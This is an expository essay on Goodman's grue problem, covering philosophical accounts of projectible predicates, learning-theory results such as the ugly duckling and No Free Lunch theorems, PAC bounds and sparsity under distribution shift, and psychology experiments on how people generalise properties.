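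His other objection is that the test works for Goodman's definition but not for the altered version common in retellings, on which a grue thing is green before t and blue afterwards. On that version, whether an emerald is grue doesn't depend on whether anyone has examined it. We therefore can't use the test to reject the hypothesis that emeralds are grue unless we already have independent reasons to think it false.

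People can sometimes avoid having to imagine what would have happened by changing how they collect examples. If the army had photographed each tank on a randomly chosen day, brightness would probably not have been correlated with nationality. It would also have broken the link between nationality and anything else that varied from day to day, including things nobody had thought of, which is an advantage over listing poisons. However, random selection can only draw on available cases, so nobody today can include emeralds first examined after t, or burritos from a machine that does not exist yet.

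### Convex regions and measurable quantities

Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that projectible predicates correspond to *convex* regions of a *conceptual space*. The space's dimensions are qualities by which we compare things, such as hue, brightness, size and weight. A region is convex if, whenever it contains two points, it also contains everything between them. For example, if two shades both count as green, so do the shades between them.

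We can test "grue" by plotting gems on two dimensions, their hue and the date on which someone first examines them. Hue runs from 0 to 100, with green below 50 and blue above it.

| Gem | Hue | First examined | Green? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 years before t | yes | yes |
| Second | 60 | 30 years after t | no | yes |
| Halfway between them | 35 | 10 years after t | yes | no |

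The first two gems are both grue, but the one halfway between them isn't, so "grue" does not pick out a convex region. "Green" does, since it covers every hue below 50 at every date. Convexity also fits the intuition about typical instances, because if we choose a few typical examples and assign each new case to the nearest one by straight-line distance, the resulting regions are always convex.

But convexity depends on the axes, just as the tightest box did. Suppose we replace hue with hue′, which equals hue for gems examined before t and 100 minus hue for the others. On these axes "grue" is convex and "green" is not. For example, the first gem has a hue′ of 10 and the second a hue′ of 40, and a gem halfway between them, with a hue′ of 25, is grue.

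A defender of Gärdenfors can say that the dimensions come before language. We see hue directly, but would have to calculate hue′ from a colour and a date. This is plausible for colours, but it means that perception or science has chosen the dimensions, and convexity only narrows the options afterwards. In the number game, if size is the only dimension, every convex region that contains 3 and 5 also contains 4, which the player knows does not fit the rule. The player needs another dimension, and could choose parity, primality or something else.

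Scorzato builds on Gärdenfors's idea to repair the preference for simple theories. The usual version of that preference faces an extreme form of the grue problem, because we can write any theory as a single short equation. Take the two laws y = x and z = 2x, and define

Ξ = (y − x)² + (z − 2x)²

Squares of real numbers are never negative, so Ξ is zero only if both laws hold. We can therefore replace the two laws with "Ξ = 0", and we could do the same with two hundred laws. A theory that explains away particular failures with ad hoc assumptions can look just as simple. Scorzato notes that scientists deal with such assumptions all the time, for example when they ask whether a device was malfunctioning on a certain day.

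His solution is to require every theory to list the quantities it treats as directly measurable. A direct measurement has to give a central value with a margin of error, and every value within that margin must be possible. We then look for the shortest formulation that has the same logical consequences as the original theory and predicts the same measurements with the same precision. Putting everything inside Ξ doesn't make a theory simpler by this standard, because in general nobody can measure Ξ directly in this way.

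Something similar happens with hue′ near t. Suppose we measure a gem's hue as 10, give or take 2, and our clock is accurate to within a second. If we take the reading so close to t that we cannot tell whether it was before or after, hue′ is either between 8 and 12 or between 88 and 92. Because there is a gap between these ranges, the reading does not count as a direct measurement of hue′.

A person who prefers "grue" could start from an instrument that measures hue′ and object that hue then has the gap. Scorzato has to deny that this instrument measures anything directly. He argues that the limits on what we can measure come from current physical laws in some cases and practical constraints in others, so his criterion relies on facts about the world as well as on notation. We learned those facts by earlier induction. He would not regard that as a failure, because he thinks a solution should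 describe scientists' choices with a general rule instead of a list, and he does not expect it to guarantee future success, which would require an answer to Hume.

The criterion is less useful for a learner whose instruments miss what matters, such as a burrito-maker that cannot detect toxins.

### Where each account puts the choice

On all these accounts, people should project "green" and not "grue". The accounts differ on what makes a predicate projectible, and so on what a learner would need besides its examples.

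| Account | What settles the choice | What the learner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman | The history of projection | A record of which classes people have projected |
| Quine | Biology, and later science | A built-in sense of similarity that it can revise |
| Lewis | The world | Knowledge of which properties are natural |
| Jackson and Godfrey-Smith | The process that produced the examples | Knowledge of how that process affected them |
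| Gärdenfors and Scorzato | The terms in which we describe things | A set of dimensions or measurable quantities |

Some of these accounts overlap. Gärdenfors's dimensions could come from biology, for example, and Scorzato's measurable quantities depend partly on physics. But the accounts can give different answers about ordinary predicates. English speakers counted whales as fish for centuries, so past usage would have supported grouping whales with cod, as would similarity in body shape. Anatomy and ancestry support grouping them with cows. Anatomy is the better guide to whether whales have gills, but someone designing a hull could reasonably go by shape.

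## Mathematical results on learning without preferred predicates

Each of these accounts gives the learner something besides its examples, such as a record of past usage or a list of measurable quantities. We can also calculate what a learner could conclude about new cases from its examples alone, if every set of things were the extension of some predicate and no predicate had an advantage over any other.

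Several proofs show that a learner with no preferred predicates can conclude nothing about cases it has not observed. Other theorems show how much a learner gains by starting with a preference.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Goodman pointed out that any two things have as many classes in common as any other two. In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a version of this for predicates and named it the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story. The theorem seems to imply that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

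Suppose there are n objects and every set of them counts as the extension of a predicate. Then any two of the objects share exactly 2^(n−2) predicates, because a shared predicate has to include both of them but can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects.

Let the objects be two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. There are eight sets of these objects, including the empty one.

| Pair | Sets containing both | Only the first | Only the second |
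|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B}, {A, B, D} | {A}, {A, D} | {B}, {B, D} |
| A and D | {A, D}, {A, B, D} | {A}, {A, B} | {D}, {B, D} |
| B and D | {B, D}, {A, B, D} | {B}, {A, B} | {D}, {A, D} |

Each pair shares two predicates, and each member of a pair has two that the other lacks. If we measure resemblance as the number of shared predicates divided by the number that at least one member has, every pair scores 2/6, or one third. The score is also one third for any larger finite number of objects. If every predicate has a weight of 1, Tversky's formula also gives every pair the same score, which is (θ − α − β) × 2^(n−2) for n objects.

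Goodman's version treats properties as classes of things, a view many philosophers reject. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out a proof that starts from predicates and what they entail. Among predicates about how a die lands, the most specific are "lands one", "lands two" and so on up to six. Every other predicate is equivalent to some of these six joined by "or", so there are 2^6, or 64, in all. Each result satisfies exactly one of the most specific predicates, and the rest of the counting argument is the same as before.

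Blumson tries several ways of shortening the list of properties, since it might be too long. If we keep only the predicates that are true of something, every pair still scores one third, because the predicates we removed were not true of either member. If we keep only the most specific predicates, two different things never share any, so every pair scores zero. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed properties like "red and square" but none formed with "not" or "or". Blumson argues that on this account each thing has at most one property, which again makes every score zero.

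He concludes that we should keep counting properties but weight them by how natural or important they are. Which objects are most alike then depends entirely on the weights. If the set {A, B} counts as 3 and every other set as 1, the two swans score 4/8 and each swan scores 2/8 with the duckling. If {A, D} gets the extra weight instead, swan A resembles the duckling more than it resembles the other swan.

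The theorem is a problem for any learner that compares new cases with its examples. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 30, 19 shares 2^28 predicates (more than 268 million) with 9 and exactly as many with 8. A player who feels that 9 is more like 19 than 8 is gives extra weight to oddness. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and Goodman's grue emeralds, and he traced both problems to logic and language.

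### Learners that consider every hypothesis

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell showed in 1980 that if a learner considers every possible concept and, ignoring similarity, takes a vote among those that fit its data, the vote on a new case is always a tie. For each concept that fits the data and includes the new case, there is another that also fits and differs only in leaving that case out, so exactly half of the concepts that fit include it.

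Take the numbers 1 to 4, and suppose we know that 3 is in the concept and 4 is not. Four concepts fit:

| Concept | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only 3 | out | out |
| 1 and 3 | in | out |
| 2 and 3 | out | in |
| 1, 2 and 3 | in | in |

Two of the four concepts include 1, and two include 2. If the learner then finds out that 1 is included, two concepts remain, and only one of them includes 2. The learner knows the answer for three of the four numbers and has no reason to expect either answer for the last.

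Mitchell concluded that a program without a bias does no better on new cases than one that merely stores its examples and looks them up. He thought some biases were legitimate. For example, if wrongly accepting a case is much worse than wrongly rejecting one, the learner should prefer more specific concepts. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument for conservative concepts.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives the number of functions that fit the examples when a problem has more than two possible answers. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen the right answers for m inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen. At any new input, each possible answer comes from exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions, or 1/k of them. This is one of the *No Free Lunch* theorems, so called because a learner that beats chance on some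 problems has to do worse than chance on others.

The paper's example uses the numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that goes back to 0 after 18, as a clock goes back to 1 after 12. An unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does it do to 0? About 288 quintillion functions fit, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which takes 0 to 0. But another function also fits:

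f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. At 0 it is −352, which equals 9 in this arithmetic because the two numbers differ by 361, a multiple of 19. So f₂ takes 0 to 9.

Family size doesn't settle the choice between f₁ and f₂. A large family can fit a few points by luck, and f₁ belongs to a small one, since there are only 361 functions of the form ax + b, compared with 130,321 cubics. But f₂ also belongs to a family of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. This family looks rigged because its first two terms come from f₂, yet if we set aside our prior liking for straight lines, the two families are in the same position. Each works well if it contains the true function and badly if the other family does. Preferring low powers of x isn't a safe general rule either. It does very badly on the function that rounds a number down to a multiple of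 ten, which is easy to describe in words.

Testing a function on more inputs doesn't make it more likely to be right on the rest. Suppose a learner picks a function at random from those that fit its examples, checks it against some inputs it had set aside, and starts again until it finds one that passes. On any input that was neither an example nor set aside for checking, that function is still right only one time in 19.

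### Learning a bias from past problems

The same paper shows that the counting argument also applies to learning from past problems which kinds of function to expect. With two inputs and the answers yes and no, there are four possible functions. Suppose a learner faces three such problems in a row and we tell it the complete solutions to the first two. Four sequences of solutions still fit, one for each possible function in the third problem, even if the first two problems had the same solution. A sequence of problems is itself a function, from the number of each problem to its solution, so a learner that knows the start of the sequence is in the same position as one that knows a few values of an ordinary function.

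*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* applies this to evolution by imagining a population of creatures, each born with one function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day has one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number when given it. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three numbers correctly. If every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of these survivors will live through a fourth day with a new number, the same rate as on the first day.

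Natural selection can eliminate grue-like predicates whose dates have passed by removing the creatures that relied on them and failed. This does not solve the problem by itself, because the survivors do better than chance on new cases only if the original population favoured some functions. The paper suggests that real populations did, because simple chemical machinery produces some functions far more often than others.

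The theorem gives every function equal weight, but almost all of the 288 quintillion are patternless lists of answers that nobody would need to learn. Nothing suggests that the problems people meet are a fair sample of these functions. Children do learn what "green" applies to, so some bias must suit the world they live in. The theorem shows only that examples alone, however many there are, cannot justify that bias.

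### The same evidence in two languages

Carnap hoped to calculate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis by assigning probabilities to all the possibilities in advance. But what counts as treating the possibilities equally again depends on how we describe them. Putnam illustrated this with the choice between length and squared length. Suppose all we know about a rod is that it is at most 1 metre long. If we spread the probability evenly over the possible lengths, the chance that the rod is shorter than half a metre is 0.5. If we spread it evenly over the possible squared lengths, the chance is 0.25, because a rod shorter than half a metre has a squared length below 0.25.

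Someone who knows the length knows its square, and vice versa, so neither description is more informative. To get a single answer, Carnap had to treat one of the two quantities as more fundamental. He accepted this kind of dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he held that degrees of confirmation are relative to a linguistic framework. If the framework determines a unique measure, a statement such as "the probability of this hypothesis on this evidence is 0.5" is true or false by the framework's rules alone. Two people with different frameworks could then give 0.5 and 0.25 for the same rod without either being mistaken.

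The philosopher Michael Titelbaum proved a much more general result in *Not Enough There There* (2010). Roughly, if evidence ever favours one hypothesis over another when logic alone does not decide between them, the favouring relation must treat some predicates differently from others.

Goodman's emeralds show how such a proof can work. Suppose a rule favours "b is P" over "b is not P" whenever a is P and has been examined and b has not, for every predicate P. If a is a green emerald, the rule favours b being green when P is "green" and b being blue when P is "grue". The rule therefore contradicts itself unless it gives some predicates special treatment, for example because they are well entrenched.

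Titelbaum's result covers every relation of evidential support, however complicated, not just rules that predict more of the same. It also explains why a learner can't use evidence to find out which predicates deserve special treatment, since interpreting that evidence would already require treating some predicates as special.

### Changing one's mind as seldom as possible

In 1999, the learning theorist Oliver Schulte proposed a way to favour "green" without choosing a language. He judged methods by whether they eventually settle on the truth and by how few times they revise their hypothesis along the way.

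Suppose a learner examines emeralds one at a time. It considers "all emeralds are green" and, for every number n, the grue-like hypothesis "the first n are green and all later ones are blue". A learner that projects "green" until it sees a blue emerald changes its mind at most once. If no blue emerald ever appears, it never changes its mind. If the tenth emerald is the first blue one, it switches to "the first nine are green and the rest are blue" and never has to change again.

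Suppose another learner has seen three green emeralds and predicts that only the first five will be green. If the sixth is also green, the learner has to give up that hypothesis. It must eventually adopt "all emeralds are green", because otherwise it would never be right in a world where they all are. A later blue emerald can then force a second change of hypothesis.

Translating the hypotheses into "grue" and "bleen" doesn't change which observations they predict, so the number of changes stays the same, and the advantage doesn't come from using short words. "All emeralds are green" is special among these hypotheses because it is the only one that no finite series of observations can single out. However many green emeralds we have seen, the switch to blue could still come later.

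David Chart replied in 2000 that the argument depends on which rival hypotheses the learner considers. We can build a different set around the hypothesis "the first five are green and all later ones are blue". Each rival agrees with this hypothesis up to some emerald, then predicts the opposite colour from it for every later one. The rival that departs from it at the sixth emerald is "all emeralds are green".

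With this set, a learner that starts by predicting five green emeralds and then blue ones changes its mind at most once. A learner that projects "green" may have to change twice. If the sixth emerald is blue, the learner must eventually adopt the hypothesis at the centre of the set, and if the tenth is then green, it must change again.

| Hypotheses the learner considers | Most changes if it projects "green" | Most changes if it predicts five green, then blue |
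|---|---|---|
| All green, or one switch from green to blue | 1 | 2 |
| Five green and then blue, or one departure from that pattern | 2 | 1 |

Schulte answered that his method tells people what to believe once they have decided which possibilities to take seriously. This seems right. The method does more than restate the problem, since it can turn a list of possibilities into a recommendation, but someone still has to supply the list.

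### Short hypotheses and large problems

Theorists of machine learning usually start from such a list. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning in 1984. It assumes that the true rule belongs to a known set of hypotheses, and that the learner meets new cases at random from the same source as its examples. Suppose the set contains H hypotheses, and we want an error rate of at most ε on new cases with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It is then enough for the learner to see

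m = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

random examples and choose any hypothesis in the set that fits them all. The proof needs only a few steps. A hypothesis that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has less than a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting m random examples. There are at most H such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits is less than H(1 − ε)^m, and this value of m makes that chance at most δ.

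The required number of examples grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. For an error rate of 10% and a 95% chance of success, a learner with a million hypotheses needs about 170 examples, and one with a billion needs about 240. A smaller set of hypotheses therefore lets us learn from fewer examples, and we can identify its members with shorter labels. This gives some support to the old advice to prefer simple hypotheses.

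But only the size of the set appears in the formula. We could replace "green" with "grue" in a million hypotheses, and the learner would need the same 170 examples. The guarantee fails if the true hypothesis is not in the set. It also doesn't apply if all the examples come from before t and the new cases from after it, because they are then not drawn from the same source.

In the study of computational complexity, the length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to state it. A language without the words "green" and "blue" can define them once in terms of "grue" and "bleen". If the definitions take up 200 bits, they make a 1,000-bit theory 20% longer but a million-bit theory only 0.02% longer. Two languages that can express the same things usually differ by a modest overhead of this kind, so the choice between them matters less for very large problems.

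This is a good reason not to worry that an odd vocabulary will make all of science unmanageable, but it's of little use for predicting the colour of the next emerald. The lengths of "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" differ by about the length of the definitions, and changing the language reverses which is shorter. The learner has to choose between these two hypotheses, and the length of the rest of its theory does not affect the choice.

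Complexity theory also shows that a learner can have the right set of hypotheses and plenty of examples and still fail. Modern cryptography relies on functions with short secret keys whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If those functions are as secure as cryptographers think, no practical program can learn to predict them from examples, even though the right hypothesis is short and fits perfectly. Finding a good hypothesis is therefore a separate problem from choosing which hypotheses to prefer.

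### Hypotheses that use few features

PAC learning gives no guarantee when new cases come from a different source than the training examples, even if the difference seems trivial. Aaronson and colleagues describe cat and dog photographs in which the corner pixel is red in training and yellow in new cases. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for red and 1 for yellow. We want the network to learn x, but it could instead learn x ⊕ y, which equals 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. The two rules agree on every training photograph, because y is always 0 there, but they disagree whenever the corner pixel is yellow.

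The computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues began an earlier line of theory that sets upper bounds on the error on new cases. The bounds weaken as the learner's hypotheses get better at distinguishing new cases from training cases. A hypothesis that looks only at the corner pixel can distinguish them perfectly, so the bounds give no assurance here.

Aaronson and colleagues obtain a guarantee by considering only sparse hypotheses. Suppose there are n features, and both the true rule and the learner's hypothesis use at most k of them. Let d be the *VC dimension* of the rules available for any k features, which is the largest number of cases that those rules can sort in every possible way. The learner then needs about

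m = C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

random examples, where C is a constant. The term k log n is the price of not knowing which features matter, and it is a low one. Going from 100 features to 10,000 only doubles it.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every sparse hypothesis that fits them has an error rate of at most ε. This holds for the training source and for any other source in which the features used by the true rule or the hypothesis have the same distribution. There are at most 2k such features, and the others can change in any way. Neither rule depends on the others, so changing them can't affect how often the two rules disagree, and the usual guarantee for a single source also applies to the other sources.

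The condition has to cover the features used by both the hypothesis and the true rule. If the learner is allowed to use two features, x ⊕ y is one of the sparse hypotheses that fit the photographs. The theorem applies to it only for new photographs in which the pixel is still red. The learner avoids x ⊕ y if it chooses the sparsest rule that fits, which uses one feature.

A more flexible version of the theorem allows the two distributions to differ. If an event involves only the features that matter and has a probability of at least ε in the new source, it must have at least r times that probability in the training source, where 0 < r ≤ 1. The learner then needs roughly 1/r times as many examples.

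If a tenth of the burritos the system will have to judge contain poison, but only a hundredth of its training burritos do, r can be at most 0.1, and the learner may need ten times as many examples as before. If the training source never produces a poisoned burrito, r would have to be zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of examples.

### A test with census data

Aaronson and colleagues also tried the idea on US census data from 2024. They trained models on people in California to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested the models on people in Texas. They limited both samples to thirty common occupations, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. The researchers started with 29 variables, such as age, education and place of birth, and gave each category its own yes-or-no column, which produced 711 columns. Only 287 of these came from the ten variables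 that this prediction task normally uses.

The models used a weighted sum of the columns, and a penalty during training pushed many of the weights to exactly zero. The researchers varied the strength of the penalty to control how many columns a model used. This table shows some of the results, averaged over five runs. The accuracy figures give equal importance to people above and below the $50,000 line.

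| Columns used | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52.2 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 101.6 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 310.8 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 603.6 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 701.8 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked when the models used about 101 columns and fell by more than nine percentage points when they used nearly all the columns. Accuracy for Californians outside the training sample varied by only a few tenths of a point, so testing a model on more cases from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

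The researchers report an association between sparsity and accuracy, and do not claim to have checked the theorem's condition. They compared how common each column was in the two states, but not how the columns combined, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses. The number of columns also doesn't explain the whole decline. Models averaging 700.6 columns scored 79.0% in Texas, while models averaging 701.8 columns with a weaker penalty scored 77.3%. The penalty also keeps the remaining weights small, which probably helped accuracy on its own.

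### Sparse in which features?

The census columns came from questions people had chosen to ask. With different features, a preference for sparse hypotheses can favour "grue". In a simplified form of the researchers' gem example, s is 0 before time t and 1 afterwards, and e is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The learner predicts whether a gem is green (1) or blue (0). A grue-coded feature u equals e before t and 1 − e afterwards.

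| Gem | s | e | u | Ordinary prediction | Grue prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald before t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sapphire before t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emerald after t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sapphire after t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ordinary prediction equals e, and the grue prediction equals u. So the ordinary hypothesis is sparser for a learner with features s and e, but the grue hypothesis is sparser for a learner with features s and u, which will therefore predict that emeralds after t are blue.

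Aaronson and colleagues' version of the theorem for weighted sums of features doesn't remove this difficulty, because no linear change of axes turns s and e into s and u. Any weighted sum of s and e, with or without an added constant, has the same total over the first and last gems in the table as over the middle two. But u totals 2 over the first and last gems and 0 over the middle two, so it isn't such a sum.

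The learner's preference then depends on how it is allowed to use a weighted sum. If it can only compare the sum with a single cutoff, then of the two hypotheses it can express only the ordinary one when it starts from s and e, and only the grue one when it starts from s and u. If it can use the sum in any way, the two hypotheses tie, because the grue prediction also needs just one sum. It is 1 exactly when s + e equals 1.

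Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the photographs so that x ⊕ y is the natural rule and x the complicated one. Their assumption that some features are distinguished is reasonable for people, but whoever chooses a machine's inputs also influences which hypotheses count as sparse.

### Preferring short programs

Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that a learner should consider every computer program and give more weight to the shorter ones. A sequence of observations gets its starting probability from all the programs that print sequences beginning with it, and each additional bit in a program halves that program's contribution (Hutter 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*). The resulting predictions soon become nearly as good as those of someone who knows the true probabilities, provided some program can calculate those probabilities. But the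 length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and Hutter calls the search for a "natural" machine the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, proved that certain recodings of the observations leave the whole family of these starting probabilities unchanged, although they can exchange one member for another. Flipping every bit after a given position is a recoding of this kind, and it turns "green throughout" into "green, then blue". So for every machine that makes green emeralds more probable, another makes grue ones more probable by exactly the same margin. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes measuring program length relative to a particular learner, including everything it can already look up, and proves that a rival can predict much better only if it contains extra information about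 the data. This makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but a learner that can look up our predicates already has our preferences built in.

### What a proof can settle

These proofs show that a learner needs some preference among predicates, and no future experiment can overturn that result because it follows from counting. Proofs can also show what a given preference achieves and how many examples it requires. Whether the preference suits emeralds or burritos is an empirical question whose answer the theorems assume.

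The sparsity theorem is equally valid for a learner that starts from the gem features s and e and for one that starts from s and u. If each may use only one feature, the theorem assumes in the first case that the ordinary colour rule is true, and in the second that the grue rule is. Both learners can fit all their examples perfectly, and no gem examined before t will show which learner's assumption is false.

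## Experiments on which properties people generalise

People learn from very few examples, so by the counting arguments they must favour some predicates before they see any evidence. To find out which ones, psychologists often invent a kind of thing that nobody has met, tell people that one example of it has a certain property, and ask how many of the others will have it too.

### One example, different properties

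Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, asked 46 University of Michigan students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. In the scenario, they came across a new bird, the shreeble, which was blue and nested in a eucalyptus tree, and a man from the Barratos tribe, who was obese and had brown skin. They also found floridium, a very rare element, which burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. For each property, the students estimated what percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos or samples of floridium would share it, and explained why. Some students read about one example of each, and others about three or twenty.

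After a single example, the most common estimate was 100% for both properties of floridium and for the man's skin colour. Estimates for the shreebles' colour and nests and for the men's obesity were lower than this even after twenty examples.

The Barratos example is a cleaner comparison than Goodman's copper and third sons because both observations are of the same man, and only the property changes. In Goodman's example, the subject changes as well. People generalise the man's colour but not his weight, and the reasons they give explain the difference.

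| Property | Students who said such things are alike | Their average estimate | Students who said such things vary | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shreeble, blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Shreeble, nests in eucalyptus | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Barratos, obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |
| Barratos, brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Floridium, green flame | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
| Floridium, conducts | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |

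(The other students gave different reasons, many of which only restated the observation.)

In 1843 John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while at other times countless instances are not. Nisbett and colleagues answer that it depends on how much we expect things of that kind to vary in the property concerned. When the students expected variety, they also gave some weight to the number of examples. Larger samples clearly raised their estimates of obesity, but the effect on their estimates of the shreebles' colour was weak enough to be due to chance.

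This explains the estimates well, but the belief that elements don't vary is itself a generalisation from past cases. It also has a grue-like rival that probably none of the students thought of.

Beliefs about variety can also shift without any new evidence. In a second study, 115 Michigan students watched films of a student making choices, such as whether to listen to classical or rock music, and guessed what 100 others had chosen. Some of them had first listed the most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university. These students generalised more than the others from the one person they saw, although their lists had nothing to do with music.

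### Category against appearance

Four-year-olds often group a fire engine with an apple, because both are red, rather than with a car. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) tested whether children this age also project properties by appearance, using sets of three pictures. In one set, an experimenter showed a tropical fish and said that it stays underwater to breathe, then showed a dolphin and said that it pops above the water to breathe. The third picture was a shark, which looked like the dolphin, but the experimenter called it a fish and asked how it breathes.

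Nineteen children each answered 20 such questions and went by category 68% of the time. Seven did so on at least 15 questions, while no child followed appearance that consistently. Twenty other children heard the shark called a dolphin, so that name and appearance agreed, and 88% of their answers followed both. Another twenty saw only the third picture and did little better than guessing (53%), which shows that the children had not known the answers beforehand. Adults, who heard less familiar facts, such as ones about the arteries of birds' hearts, went by category 86% of the time.

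The children did not treat every property like this. In a later study, they were told that the fish weighed 20 pounds and the dolphin 100, and were asked how much the shark weighed. For properties like weight, children chose by category 49% of the time, no more often than chance. But four of the 20 children consistently went by appearance, and four consistently went by category. Those who went by category were projecting a property they should not have, since a big fish doesn't weigh the same as a little one just because both are fish.

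Children still went by category 63% of the time when the experimenter used different names for two members of a category, such as "rabbit" and "bunny" or "rose" and "flower". When they only had to decide which coloured dot to put on a picture, they went by category 57% of the time, which could be chance. The difference suggests that they were using the category rather than just matching words, but it is small. Some psychologists think that young children treat a shared name as just one more way in which two things are alike.

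The experimenter also made the task easier by telling the children which category the third animal belonged to. Children find it harder to work out the category themselves. Gelman and Markman cite experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil in which an animal looked exactly like a skunk but had a raccoon's heart and bones and gave birth to raccoons. The youngest children said it was a skunk, and children did not accept that its insides mattered until about second grade. A category name can also mislead. A learner that projects "safe to eat" to everything called a burrito will accept a poisoned burrito.

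### A different respect for each property

No single ranking of how similar familiar animals are to one another would predict what adults infer about them. Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, told people that one kind of animal had a property and asked how likely another kind was to have it. Heit (2000), in *Properties of inductive reasoning*, gives an example in which people made stronger inferences to hawks from chickens, which are also birds, than from tigers, which also hunt, if the property was having a liver with two chambers. If it was a preference for feeding at night, the inference from tigers was stronger.

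In a further experiment, people rated how similar pairs of animals were in anatomy or in behaviour. Only the anatomical ratings helped predict inferences about anatomy. Both sets helped predict inferences about behaviour, which makes sense if people think an animal's body affects what it does.

These results partly answer Goodman's complaint that "similar" is a blank to be filled, because the property we ask about helps to fill it. But someone has to know that feeding at night goes with hunting and not with having feathers. People sometimes even generalise more readily from a less similar example. Heit describes an experiment in which people judged whether German shepherds can bite through barbed wire. They found it a better argument that poodles can than that Dobermans can, although Dobermans are much more like German shepherds. Presumably they reasoned that if a weak dog can do it, a strong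 one can. Similarly, a person who knows what botulinum does could ignore how alike two burritos are and ask how the filling was stored.

### The size principle

Several examples together can narrow a concept much more than one can. The psychologist Tenenbaum studied this in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, using a number game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100. Eight people saw one or four numbers chosen at random from those the program accepted, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others.

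After seeing only the number 16, people were unsure about most other numbers, though they thought 8 more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepted only powers of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no obvious rule, they accepted numbers in that range and became doubtful about numbers two or three steps outside it.

Tenenbaum describes the rules people chose as roughly the most specific ones that covered the examples and were psychologically simple. This description is very close to Yudkowsky's definition of a conservative concept, although nobody had told the participants to be cautious.

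His explanation is the *size principle*. Suppose that a hypothesis h contains |h| numbers, and that each example is a random draw from them. Every number in h then has a chance of 1/|h| of turning up on each draw, so the probability of a particular series of n examples is

p(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

if h contains all of them, and zero otherwise. Each new example that fits therefore multiplies the support for h by one over its size. If the program accepted all 50 even numbers, it would be a remarkable coincidence for four random ones all to be powers of two. There are only six powers of two in the range, leaving out 1, so on that hypothesis the same examples are far less surprising.

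| Hypothesis | Numbers it contains | Probability of drawing 16, 8, 2, 64 | Compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | about 4,800 times lower |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | – |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | 2.1 times higher |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 5.1 times higher |

After 16 alone, "powers of two" is only about eight times better supported than "even numbers", which is why one example leaves people unsure. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the last two rows show that "powers of two except 32" is better supported than "powers of two", and a list of only the examples is the best supported, as we would expect from the problem with tight boundaries.

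The *prior* excludes these hypotheses. It is the probability that a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any examples. By Bayes' rule, the final probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior multiplied by its score for size. "Powers of two" ends up more probable than "powers of two except 32" only if its prior is more than 2.1 times as high. With more examples, the score for size would eventually outweigh the prior. After twenty random draws without a 32, the version with the exception scores 38 times higher, and we should start to suspect that the program rejects 32.

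Tenenbaum's model could not reach that conclusion because he did not include the hypothesis. He gave the model 5,083 hypotheses, of which 5,050 were ranges of consecutive numbers and 33 were mathematical properties such as being odd, square, prime or a multiple of seven. He chose these two types because they resembled the groups that emerged when other researchers analysed people's judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and one that always picked the smallest hypothesis on the list accounted for 47%, because it generalised too narrowly after a single example. This is good evidence that people use something like the size principle, but the choice of predicates was itself based on people's judgments.

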